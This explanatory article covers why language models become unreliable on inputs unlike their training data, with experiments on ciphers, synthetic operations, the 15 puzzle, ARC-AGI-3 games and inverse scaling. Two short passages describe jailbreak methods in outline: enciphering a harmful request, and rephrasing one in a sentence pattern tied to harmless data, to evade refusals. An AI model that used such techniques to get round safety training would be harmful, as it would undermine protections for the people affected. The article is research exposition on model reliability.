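# When inputs fall outside a language model's training distribution: why models become unreliable, and how to tell

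## What it means for an input to lie outside the training distribution

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Its developers train a neural network on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting the network's internal numbers until it does well at assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a word or a fragment of one. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools all work by making these predictions. The text that a user types in is called a prompt, and the model continues it.

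Language models work best on text that resembles what they learned from, which is usually called the training distribution. You can think of it as a source that emits texts one after another, some kinds often and others rarely. It frequently produces news reports, recipes and Python code, but hardly ever chess problems in Welsh verse. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) treat this source as one of the things that define the problem a language model has to solve, along with the prediction task and the network's design. They expect a model's odd weaknesses to follow from that problem, much as human back pain follows from a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

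An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the source of the training data would never or almost never produce. The main difficulty is deciding how rare an input must be to count as OOD.

### Why a new sentence is not enough

An input lies outside the training distribution if the source of the training data doesn't produce texts of that kind. The exact text being new isn't enough, because most sentences longer than a few words are new. Ten plausible words at each of twenty positions would allow 10²⁰ sentences, far more than any training corpus holds. A model therefore receives unseen sentences in nearly every conversation, and usually handles them adequately. Low probability isn't enough either, because any particular long text has a tiny probability, so a test for improbable strings would flag almost everything.

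*Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested language models on clues from the American quiz show Jeopardy!. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, answered 67% of about 530,000 older clues and 65% of 8,950 clues that aired after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, scored 96% on older clues and 95% on later ones, in samples of 300. The paper calls this "out-of-distribution reach", which seems generous, because the later clues come from the same show in the same format and presumably draw on much the same facts. Under the classical definition, given in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), data are in-distribution when the process that generates them is indistinguishable from the process behind the training examples, as when a model is trained on some UN documents and tested on others. By that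 standard, the later clues were probably in-distribution, even though they aired too late to be in the training data.

People also make the opposite mistake and assume that a task unfamiliar to them lies outside the training distribution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a task may be new to the user and still closely resemble pretraining material. For example, a lawyer may never have seen an appeal over Norwegian fishing quotas, but the web may still contain some.

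### Rare inputs and absent ones

The tail of the training distribution consists of inputs that are rare but present. In C4, a public collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found the phrase "in alphabetical order" 95,492 times and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times. The second phrase is about 150 times rarer, but it still appears in the data.

Good average performance is weak evidence that a model can handle rare inputs. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) describes a simplified picture in which each skill *i* is used with frequency *pᵢ* and a model learns skills from the most common to the least. Its average error is then roughly the sum of the *pᵢ* for the skills it still lacks. A rare skill has a tiny *pᵢ*, so a model can lack it entirely and still have a very low average error.

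Inputs that never appear in the training data raise a harder problem, and Zhao gives a short proof of it. Suppose the training source never produces inputs from some region *A*, but users do send them. Two rules for the right answer can agree everywhere outside *A* and give opposite answers inside it. Both rules produce the same training data, so the learner ends up with the same model either way, and that model is wrong in *A* under at least one of the rules. More data of the same kind or a bigger network would not help. One example is the meaning of an abbreviation that the staff of one hospital ward invented last month.

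The proof assumes that nothing connects *A* to the rest of the world, but often something does. For example, if every letter in a message has been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet, anyone who understands the procedure can undo the shift, even if they have never seen one of that size. A model that has not seen such inputs in training may or may not fail on them, depending on whether it learned the general rule or only its common instances.

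### One model, several training distributions

"The" training distribution is a simplification, because developers train a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, the next-word exercise described above. Post-training follows and has several parts. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good responses, and preference training uses comparisons between responses. Reasoning training relies on problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and code. Safety training uses requests that the model should refuse or handle with care. A company may then fine-tune the model on its own examples. Each stage has its own mix of text, with many examples of some kinds and few of others.

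*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines out-of-distribution inputs relative to each stage of training. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data "in some specified sense", for instance if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. It is out-of-distribution for the model if that is true of any stage that matters to the task. The paper gives the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining covered the code, but instruction tuning did not cover the format, so the model fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge. Rewriting the request might fix that, but pasting in a programming manual probably would not.

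The same gap can exist between pretraining and safety training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a model's refusals, as a form of out-of-distribution input. For example, a model can read a harmful request written in a letter cipher because the web contains plenty of enciphered text. But safety training may have included few or no enciphered requests, and if so, the model may not refuse.

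Broad pretraining may not make up for a narrow later stage of training. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) held the pretrained model fixed and varied only which users' prompts were used for instruction tuning. On prompts from a given group of users, models tuned on another group's prompts usually did worse than models tuned on that group's own, so the shared pretraining had not closed the gap.

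In preference training, the unfamiliar text can come from the model itself. Raters compare responses written by an earlier version of the model. Training then changes the model, and it may begin to write responses unlike any the raters saw. Zhao describes this as a moving target because the model may drift further from the rated examples as developers optimize harder against the learned preferences.

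### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the prompts a service receives, taken as a whole rather than one at a time. If *x* is an input and *y* is its right answer, the probability of meeting the pair is *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*), where the first factor is how common the input is and the second is how the answer depends on it. The same probability can be written as *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*). The standard names for types of shift are based on which of these factors has changed.

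| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | A prompt that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs arrive | The rule linking input to answer | "wen does my warranty run out pls", sent to an assistant tuned on formal emails |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | What the inputs look like for a given answer | "Is this email a scam?", in a mailbox with far fewer scams than the training examples |
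| Concept shift | The rule linking input to answer | Possibly the inputs themselves | "Which team does Messi play for?", after he has changed clubs |

Label shift is the least intuitive of these. Suppose an email contains features that are nine times as likely in a scam as in honest mail. If half of the training emails were scams, the chance that this one is a scam is 90%. In a mailbox where one email in a hundred is a scam, the chance for the same email is about 8%. A model that carries over the training proportions will raise mostly false alarms in that mailbox.

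The Messi question comes from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which notes that a model trained before 2023 may still favor Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Looking for strange inputs is unlikely to catch this error, because the question is still ordinary and only the correct answer has changed.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "semantic shift" to cover both a changed rule and new categories, such as a fox shown to a classifier that learned only cats and dogs. Zhao uses the same phrase for a change in some hidden mechanism or instruction. He also warns against naming a shift without checking the part that should have stayed fixed. For example, the warranty prompt is a pure covariate shift only if customers who text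 have the same contract as customers who send formal emails. Real cases also tend to mix the kinds of shift, as when a clinician asks about a new drug in a new group of patients, an example Wang and colleagues mention.

### Unusual wording, unusual task, unusual answer

Distribution shifts describe whole streams of prompts. For a single request, McCoy and colleagues distinguish between the probability of the input, the probability of the task and the probability of the correct output. Shift ciphers are a good running example because all three can vary while the procedure stays the same.

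A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, turns "Well" into "Jryy" and is common online because forum users hide spoilers and puzzle hints with it. A shift of 12, which turns "Well" into "Iqxx", is no harder to undo, but it is over 100 times rarer in web text.

Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places is a more unusual task than decoding one that shifts each letter by 13. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, received the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in both ciphers. It decoded the 13-place version perfectly, but for the 12-place version it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

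Now keep the shift at 13 and hide a peculiar sentence, so that the *answer* is unusual. The correct solution to one of the test messages was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users". GPT-4 turned Annathon into Annabeth and Copyright into Prophetic. It may seem odd that the likelihood of the answer should matter at all, since decoding leaves no room for judgment. The explanation uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

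*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

If a model understood the cipher perfectly, the left-hand factor would be zero for every output except the correct one, and it wouldn't matter how common each output was. But a model understands the cipher only approximately, so several candidate sentences keep some probability, and the model can choose a more common sentence over the correct one.

Unusual *wording* is a property of the input. For example, a model asked to convert plain English into rot-13 will have seen the enciphered form of "time" more often in training than that of "emit", so it has less relevant experience with a sentence full of rarer words. McCoy and colleagues expected the input's rarity to have a weaker effect than the answer's rarity, and it did. The input's rarity should matter only where the task depends on experience with those particular words, whereas the answer's rarity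 can matter whenever the model is at all uncertain.

The distinction is useful beyond ciphers, because a prompt can look normal and still be unusual. "Put these names in reverse alphabetical order" is plainly worded, but the task is fairly rare. "Copy out this inscription, keeping the stonemason's spelling mistakes" is also plainly worded, and the task is common, but the correct answer is a string of words that almost nobody writes.

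### Is the term well defined for models trained on the web?

The classical definition compares the source of an input with the source of the training data, but for large language models the training data is mostly hidden. Wang and colleagues describe pretraining data as frequently "partially observable or unobservable", especially for proprietary models. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) adds that fine-tuning and alignment data are usually private too, and that developers are using so much of the existing public text that even new test sets probably overlap with it.

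The complaint is not new. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several years of experiments, has a category called "assumed shift" for studies that take the difference between training and test data for granted. It discusses the wug test, in which psychologists ask children for the plural of an invented word. With an undisclosed corpus, researchers cannot easily tell whether a supposedly invented word was new to the model. (The word "wug" certainly isn't; the test is famous.)

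Some researchers argue that many supposed out-of-distribution tests never leave the distribution. Their best evidence comes from outside language. Earlier image models learned from photographs alone and struggled with sketches and paintings, while CLIP, which learned from web images, seemed to handle both. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed everything except natural photographs from a web-scale training set and found that models trained on what remained still struggled with other styles. It concludes that training on the web "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reached a similar result. Its test sets consisted of chemical or structural groups missing from the training data, but many of these sets fell inside the region that the training data already covered in the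 model's internal representation, so the chemist's categories were the wrong way to judge what was new to the model.

Even for models trained on the web, it is possible to build inputs that are plausibly outside the training distribution. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six kinds of image distortion to be new to such models. The distortions were hard for current models, but the best models still matched or beat the best human observers, so a broadly trained model does not necessarily fail on such inputs. Inventing a kind of text that the web lacks is probably harder than inventing a new image distortion.

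Another objection is that the label "out-of-distribution" covers too many things. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticize defining it as any difference in distribution, because almost any two datasets would qualify. They distinguish four meanings, including transformed versions of a distribution and its complement. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found evidence that such distinctions matter. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, and tracked their scores on several out-of-distribution test sets. After controlling for performance on familiar data, they found that scores on some pairs of test sets rose together while scores on other pairs moved in opposite directions, and which pairs did so depended on the model. A good score on one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence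 that a model will be reliable on another.

In practice, researchers use proxies to judge whether an input lies outside the training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* acknowledges that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for massively pretrained models, so it starts with a small model trained from scratch on typo-free, machine-written children's stories, for which any typo is almost certainly new. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and found that it closely tracks how often the text's word sequences occur in OLMo 2's open training data. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) judges the novelty of a model's output by searching the pretraining data for passages of similar meaning. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor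 in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes excluding test items that fall within a small distance of any training example, though it leaves open how to define similarity and how close is too close.

That gap matters because the choice of measure can decide whether an input counts as outside the distribution. For example, a request to decode a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places differs from one for a 13-place shift only in the number and the encoded text. A search by meaning would probably place the two requests close together, even though people use one of the ciphers about a hundred times as often as the other.

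## What models do with inputs unlike their training data

When a commercial model gets an odd request wrong, outsiders usually can't tell whether the request was unfamiliar or just hard, because they can't see the training data. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a small model on data they generate themselves, so they know exactly what the training data contains.

### An experiment with fully known training data

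Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an artificial language called DataAlchemy. It consists of strings of two to six capital letters, plus markers that name operations to perform on them. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from scratch on this language alone.

Most of the experiments use two operations. The letter shift is rot-13, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The position shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In a typical problem, the model must apply two operations in a given order and write the intermediate string before the final one. This is a miniature chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. For a letter shift followed by a position shift, the correct chain is APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN.

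Two operations make four ordered pairs. The researchers varied which pairs the model was trained on and which it was tested on. An output counted as an exact match only if the steps and the answer were both right.

| Condition | Example of training problems | Example of test problems | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | Letters then positions | Letters then positions | 100% |
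| New combination of known operations | Letters then positions; positions then letters; positions twice | Letters twice | 0.01% |
| Combination with one unseen operation | Letters twice | Letters then positions | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | Positions twice | Letters twice | 0% |

The two scores of 0% are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because those test examples used a marker that never occurred in training. The model had no way to learn what the marker meant, and a person with the same data would also fail.

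The 0.01% score is more informative, because the model had been trained on both operations. It got the first step right every time and then almost always gave the wrong answer. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model trained only on letter shifts followed by position shifts was asked to shift the letters of HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift, but then shifted the positions and answered HFCU.

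The training data help explain this error. In the table's example of a new combination, every training problem that began with a letter shift continued with a position shift, so the rule "after a letter shift, shift the positions" fit the data as well as the rule "do whatever the second marker names". The model behaved as if it had learned the narrower rule. A person would probably have guessed the broader one, because people have followed many other instructions in sequence.

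The remaining 0.01% was also a coincidence. The paper traces it to strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA, so the wrong operation gives the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, one for each starting letter. That is about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01% and supports the paper's explanation.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. Models trained to replace letters and then shift their positions were tested on the reverse order, and they got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. Given APPLE, such a model writes NCCYR instead of PPLEA as its intermediate step, but it still reaches CCYRN because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Someone who checked only the answers would conclude that the model had learned the new order.

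To remove this loophole, the researchers added a third operation, which reverses the string. Reversing and then shifting positions gives a different result from shifting first. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got both the answer and the steps wrong every time. On new combinations involving reversal, models still mostly failed, but exact match reached 7% in one test and 9% in another.

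### Changes of length and format

A model trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. When asked to apply a letter shift and then a position shift to IGLLQ, it answered TYYV. The correct answer was TYYDV, so the model's answer was close but had four letters, like the strings in its training data.

Models had similar trouble when the number of steps changed. One model had practised only double letter shifts, which return a string to its original form. When asked for a single shift of AABD, it wrote out extra letters and then answered AABD, the correct answer for two shifts, instead of NNOQ. Training models on texts of varied lengths improved their results on unfamiliar lengths, but padding every example to the same length did not.

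To test the effect of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the test problems at rates from 5% to 30%. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose, and insertions usually lowered it most. Changes to the string or the operation markers reduced accuracy more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

Models recovered quickly when the researchers fine-tuned them on data that included a few examples of the unseen combination. About 15 examples in 100,000 were generally enough. If the full set had one example for each four-letter string, that would be about 70 examples.

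Seventy fine-tuning examples can't cover hundreds of thousands of strings one by one, so the model must have applied the new combination of operations to strings on which it had never seen that combination used. The paper's description of such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly enlarges the region a model can handle therefore seems too pessimistic about this result. The model probably lacked information about what the new combination required, since it could already carry out the individual operations. Fine-tuning helped less when the strings themselves were unfamiliar, and it stopped helping once its examples differed from the test strings by three edits.

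### Does the mathematics show that failure must follow?

The paper supports its experiments with a theorem. It measures the difference between the source of the training data and the source of the test questions by their total variation distance, Δ. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of cases. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

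*R*(test) ≤ *R*(train) + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here *R*(test) is the expected error on test questions, *R*(train) is the average error on the *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss on one case. The last term accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative, and it shrinks as *n* grows.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so *B* is 1. Suppose also that half of the test questions are of a kind that never occurs in training, while the other half match the training data. Then Δ is 0.5, and the middle term is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. The theorem's bound is therefore uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. A model that makes no mistakes on the familiar half has an error rate of at most 0.5. The theorem's bound is higher because it includes a factor of 2 that is unnecessary when losses are never negative.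 Without that factor, the middle term is 0.5.

Even the tighter version is only an upper bound, so a large value does not show that the error will be large. For example, a short program that carries out the named operations would make no errors on five-letter strings, even if its author had tested it only on four-letter ones. Yet Δ would be 1, and the bound would permit total failure. The evidence that language models do fail on such inputs therefore comes from the experiments.

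The proof also has a gap. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Using the inequality this way requires fixing the model before drawing the sample, but training adjusts the model to fit the sample.

A model that stores its 10,000 training examples and answers every other question wrongly has a training error of 0. If the test questions come from the same source, Δ is also 0, and with δ at 0.05 the formula limits the test error to about 1.2%. But if questions rarely repeat, the true error is close to 100%. The formula would be valid if *R*(train) were the error on a fresh sample not used in training, or if the formula included a term for the range of models that training might have produced.

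A separate theorem in the paper does predict failure, with accuracy falling exponentially as unfamiliar elements accumulate. However, this result follows almost directly from the theorem's assumption that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1.

### What small models can show about large ones

Training small models from scratch gives good evidence about causes, because the researchers could change the mix of training problems, hold everything else fixed and measure how performance changed. They can be fairly sure that missing examples caused the failures in this setting. Using larger networks didn't solve the problem, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

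But these models were trained only on DataAlchemy data. A frontier model's pretraining data contain vast numbers of instructions to do one thing and then another, in recipes, manuals and code. Such a model may have learned to follow steps in order, which would make a new pair of steps much less novel to it. The experiments can't show how often frontier models are given combinations that their training didn't prepare them for.

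Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on DataAlchemy problems. Both scored 100% on combinations of operations seen in training. On new combinations of the same operations, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After fine-tuning on only two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems. When 5% of the symbols were altered, LLaMA's score fell to 32% and Qwen's to 10%.

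As in Seegmiller and Preum's experiment, broad pretraining didn't make up for a narrow later training stage. This matters to a company that fine-tunes a model on one rigid template and then changes the template. The results are less relevant to an ordinary user who explains the operations in English to a model not fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuning was also heavy, at 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples.

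A second experiment with known training data had more mixed results. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT model on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data contained a million random boards, each paired with a solution from a "teacher" algorithm. The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the moves the teacher would have chosen. It can't have memorized the solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the test boards weren't in the training data.

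The same model failed on a board one move from solved. Given an already solved board, it made several moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It assigned its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The model learned a method that worked on new, well-scrambled boards but failed on easy ones, because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. People therefore can't reliably judge how familiar a task is to a model by how hard it seems to them.

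### Familiar answers, repetition and invention

If an input gives a model no useful information, the model's best guess depends only on the training data. When a model predicts a number and training penalizes squared error, that guess is the average of the training answers. When it predicts words, the best guess is to give each word a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Research on predictable extrapolation explores the idea that networks drift towards such a default as inputs become less like the training data, which would make their errors somewhat predictable.

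Language models may be better described as falling back to the nearest familiar task than to an average. In DataAlchemy, the models usually applied one known combination in full instead of blending several. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models given examples of a new function often reverted to similar functions from pretraining.

Models can also fall back on different kinds of bad text. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied this in *From Loops to Oops* by asking models for more facts than exist, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. They sorted the errors into three kinds. A model may repeat an earlier item word for word. It may produce degenerate text, which follows a repetitive pattern with small changes, such as a series of near-identical web addresses. Or it may invent a plausible fact, which researchers often call a hallucination.

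Weaker models mostly repeated themselves, while stronger ones invented more. This was true whether models were stronger because of more parameters, more pretraining or instruction tuning, and it remained true when the researchers stopped asking for a fixed number of items. Across the Pythia family of open models, repeated items fell from an average of 16.4 in smaller models to 9.7 in larger ones, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

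The inputs that came closest to having no basis in the training data were prompts with made-up names. The researchers asked for 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura", who doesn't exist. Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of the items in such lists, and larger ones invented over 30%. None declined to answer.

Within a single output, a model usually went through these behaviors in the reverse order, from correct facts to invented ones and then to repetition. The researchers took this as a sign of rising uncertainty as the model ran out of facts it had learned. Later items in a long list therefore deserve more suspicion than earlier ones.

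Simple remedies tended to reduce one kind of error but increase another. Choosing words more randomly reduced repetition but led models to make up more facts. Nearly all instruction-tuned models also made up more when asked to give only facts they were sure of.

These models are now old, and their exact rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Even in 2024, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B was a partial exception. It often stopped early or changed the subject, although the facts it did give were about as likely to be invented as before. The finding that stronger models shift from repetition to invention is still useful because it explains why a capable model's errors may be hard to notice, since a false biography can read perfectly well while a looping paragraph is obviously broken.

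### Answering the sentence pattern

Models sometimes respond to a question's grammar more than to its meaning. In experiments, Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found that models can link a sequence of parts of speech to a topic (Zewe, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, MIT News). If many training questions about countries share the sequence in "Where is Paris located?", that sequence becomes a cue for the topic. A model might then answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but no meaning.

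To test this, the researchers built training data in which each subject had only one sentence pattern. They then kept the pattern and replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The models often gave the original answer even when the question was nonsense. When the researchers kept the meaning and changed the pattern, the models often failed. The same weakness significantly lowered the performance of existing models, including GPT-4 and Llama.

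The failures on reworded questions are the more worrying of these results. A person might also answer "France" to a garbled question about Paris, assuming the speaker had made a mistake. But there is no sensible reason for a model to fail a question it can otherwise answer just because someone rearranged the sentence. A customer who phrases a common question unusually might get worse help than one who uses the standard wording.

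The same effect let some harmful requests get past a model's refusals when the researchers phrased them in a pattern that the model associated with harmless data. The researchers had not yet studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, so it is unclear how much the problem affects them.

### Mistaking a new game for a known one

The most detailed record of frontier models facing unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. People designed each game by hand to be new. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline.

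ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of only 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize examined 160 recorded attempts, along with the models' accounts of their reasoning, and found three common failures.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one button rotated a bucket and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined these actions to paint the target picture.

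The models also mistook new games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Once a model had misidentified the game, it wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. A learned expectation that outweighs the evidence in the prompt is called a strong prior.

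A lucky success could also reinforce a mistaken belief. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered.

Unfamiliarity was only one cause of low scores. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest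 in a better score, but its explanation is plausible, because a model can't easily learn a game if its earlier conclusions are deleted.

Newer models do far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes a model that turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the most recent results, from the foundation's December announcement, are higher still.

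| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The software harness around GPT-6 Astra clearly contributed to its near-perfect result but can't fully explain it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the result to the harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7% on the standard harness, far above any GPT-5.5 result.

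Good record-keeping can also help less capable models. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system around an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system uses short bursts of moves to test ideas about a game, then writes confirmed rules and rejected ideas to files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

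The early ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore not good evidence that current models can't handle new games. It is less clear what the later scores show about unfamiliar inputs in general. Models may have become better at exploring and revising their ideas, which would help with many new tasks. Developers may also have trained them on more games of this kind, which would bring the games closer to the training distribution.

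### Symptoms a user can see

None of the mistakes below proves that an input was unfamiliar, because models also make them on familiar tasks that are hard. An answer without them can still be wrong, as the confident errors on the 15 puzzle show.

- **The answer fits a more common request.** The model does the usual second step, or follows the rules of a well-known game, despite what the prompt says.
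- **The steps and the answer don't match.** Either can be right while the other is wrong.
- **The output has the usual size or layout.** For example, the model returns four items when the task calls for five.
- **Rewording changes the answer.** The meaning is the same, but a less common sentence structure produces a different result.
- **Details become doubtful as the output gets longer.** Names or facts that nobody can verify appear first, followed by repetition.
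- **The model keeps a theory that has stopped working.** It explains away failed attempts, or repeats them, when it should reconsider the rules.

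## Why a larger model can do worse on unusual inputs

A stronger model can often handle an unusual request that a weaker one mishandled, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games. But on some unusual inputs, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Most of the well-known examples involve older models, and later models handle many of them well. There are newer examples, but in some of them the larger model may have looked worse only because of how researchers prompted or scored it.

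### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The main collection of examples comes from a public contest, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. The organizers offered cash prizes for tasks on which larger language models performed worse. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest of three categories, partly because many of the tasks didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

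The organizers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose training used between about 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. A "larger" model here is one trained with more computation, because it had more parameters, more data or both. Contestants developed their tasks on GPT-3, and the organizers also ran them on private models, so a task that relied on a quirk of GPT-3 was unlikely to win. Human reviewers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

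On ten of the eleven tasks, the organizers gave the models a prompt with a fixed set of possible answers and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each, rather than having the models write out an answer.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of inverse scaling. The prompts below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Proposed cause | Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Tempting answer |
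|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Redefine | Redefine π as 462. What is its first digit? | 4 | 3 |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. So he has no pet. Is that conclusion correct? | Yes | No |
| Distractor task | NeQA | A beagle is not a type of what: dog or pigeon? | Pigeon | Dog |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He played and earned $5. Did he decide well? | No | Yes |

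In Redefine, the prompt contradicts something the model has learned from a lot of text. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

The Modus Tollens task is named after a rule of logic: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. People often misapply this rule, so training text probably contains the same mistake. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. That drop looks dramatic partly because the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would have scored perfectly without being able to apply the rule.

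NeQA is an existing science quiz with "not" inserted into the questions. Small models scored close to chance. Larger models could identify a beagle as a dog but didn't account for the "not", so they scored below chance.

David's bet was bad, because its average result is 0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70. Hindsight Neglect puts ten solved examples before the question about his bet. Their answers are all correct, but every good bet in them won and every bad bet lost, so the rule "a bet was wise if it paid off" fits them as well as the intended rule. The small models trained on DataAlchemy also ended up with the wrong rule when their examples fit more than one.

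### Which of these failures involve unfamiliar inputs?

Redefine and NeQA are the clearest examples of unusual inputs that closely resemble very common ones. Web pages very often give the value of π as 3.14 and almost never as 462. Similarly, it is much more common to state that a beagle is a type of dog than to ask in a quiz what a beagle isn't.

Other winning tasks had the same structure. In Resisting Correction, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo such as "prios" for "priors". In Memo Trap, it must write a famous saying with a different ending. McKenzie and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues in which the prompt swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions. Larger models completed these programs less accurately than smaller ones.

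Hindsight Neglect is a less clear case of an unusual input. Its final question differs from the ten examples before it but isn't unusual in itself. The shift is between two parts of the prompt, so a model could encounter it even if its training data contained plenty of questions about bets.

On McKenzie and colleagues' explanation, the failure on Modus Tollens is not an out-of-distribution failure. If a larger model repeats a fallacy because people often commit it, the model has learned its training distribution well, including the mistakes in it. The same goes for models that repeat popular misconceptions. Checking prompts for unfamiliarity wouldn't catch either problem.

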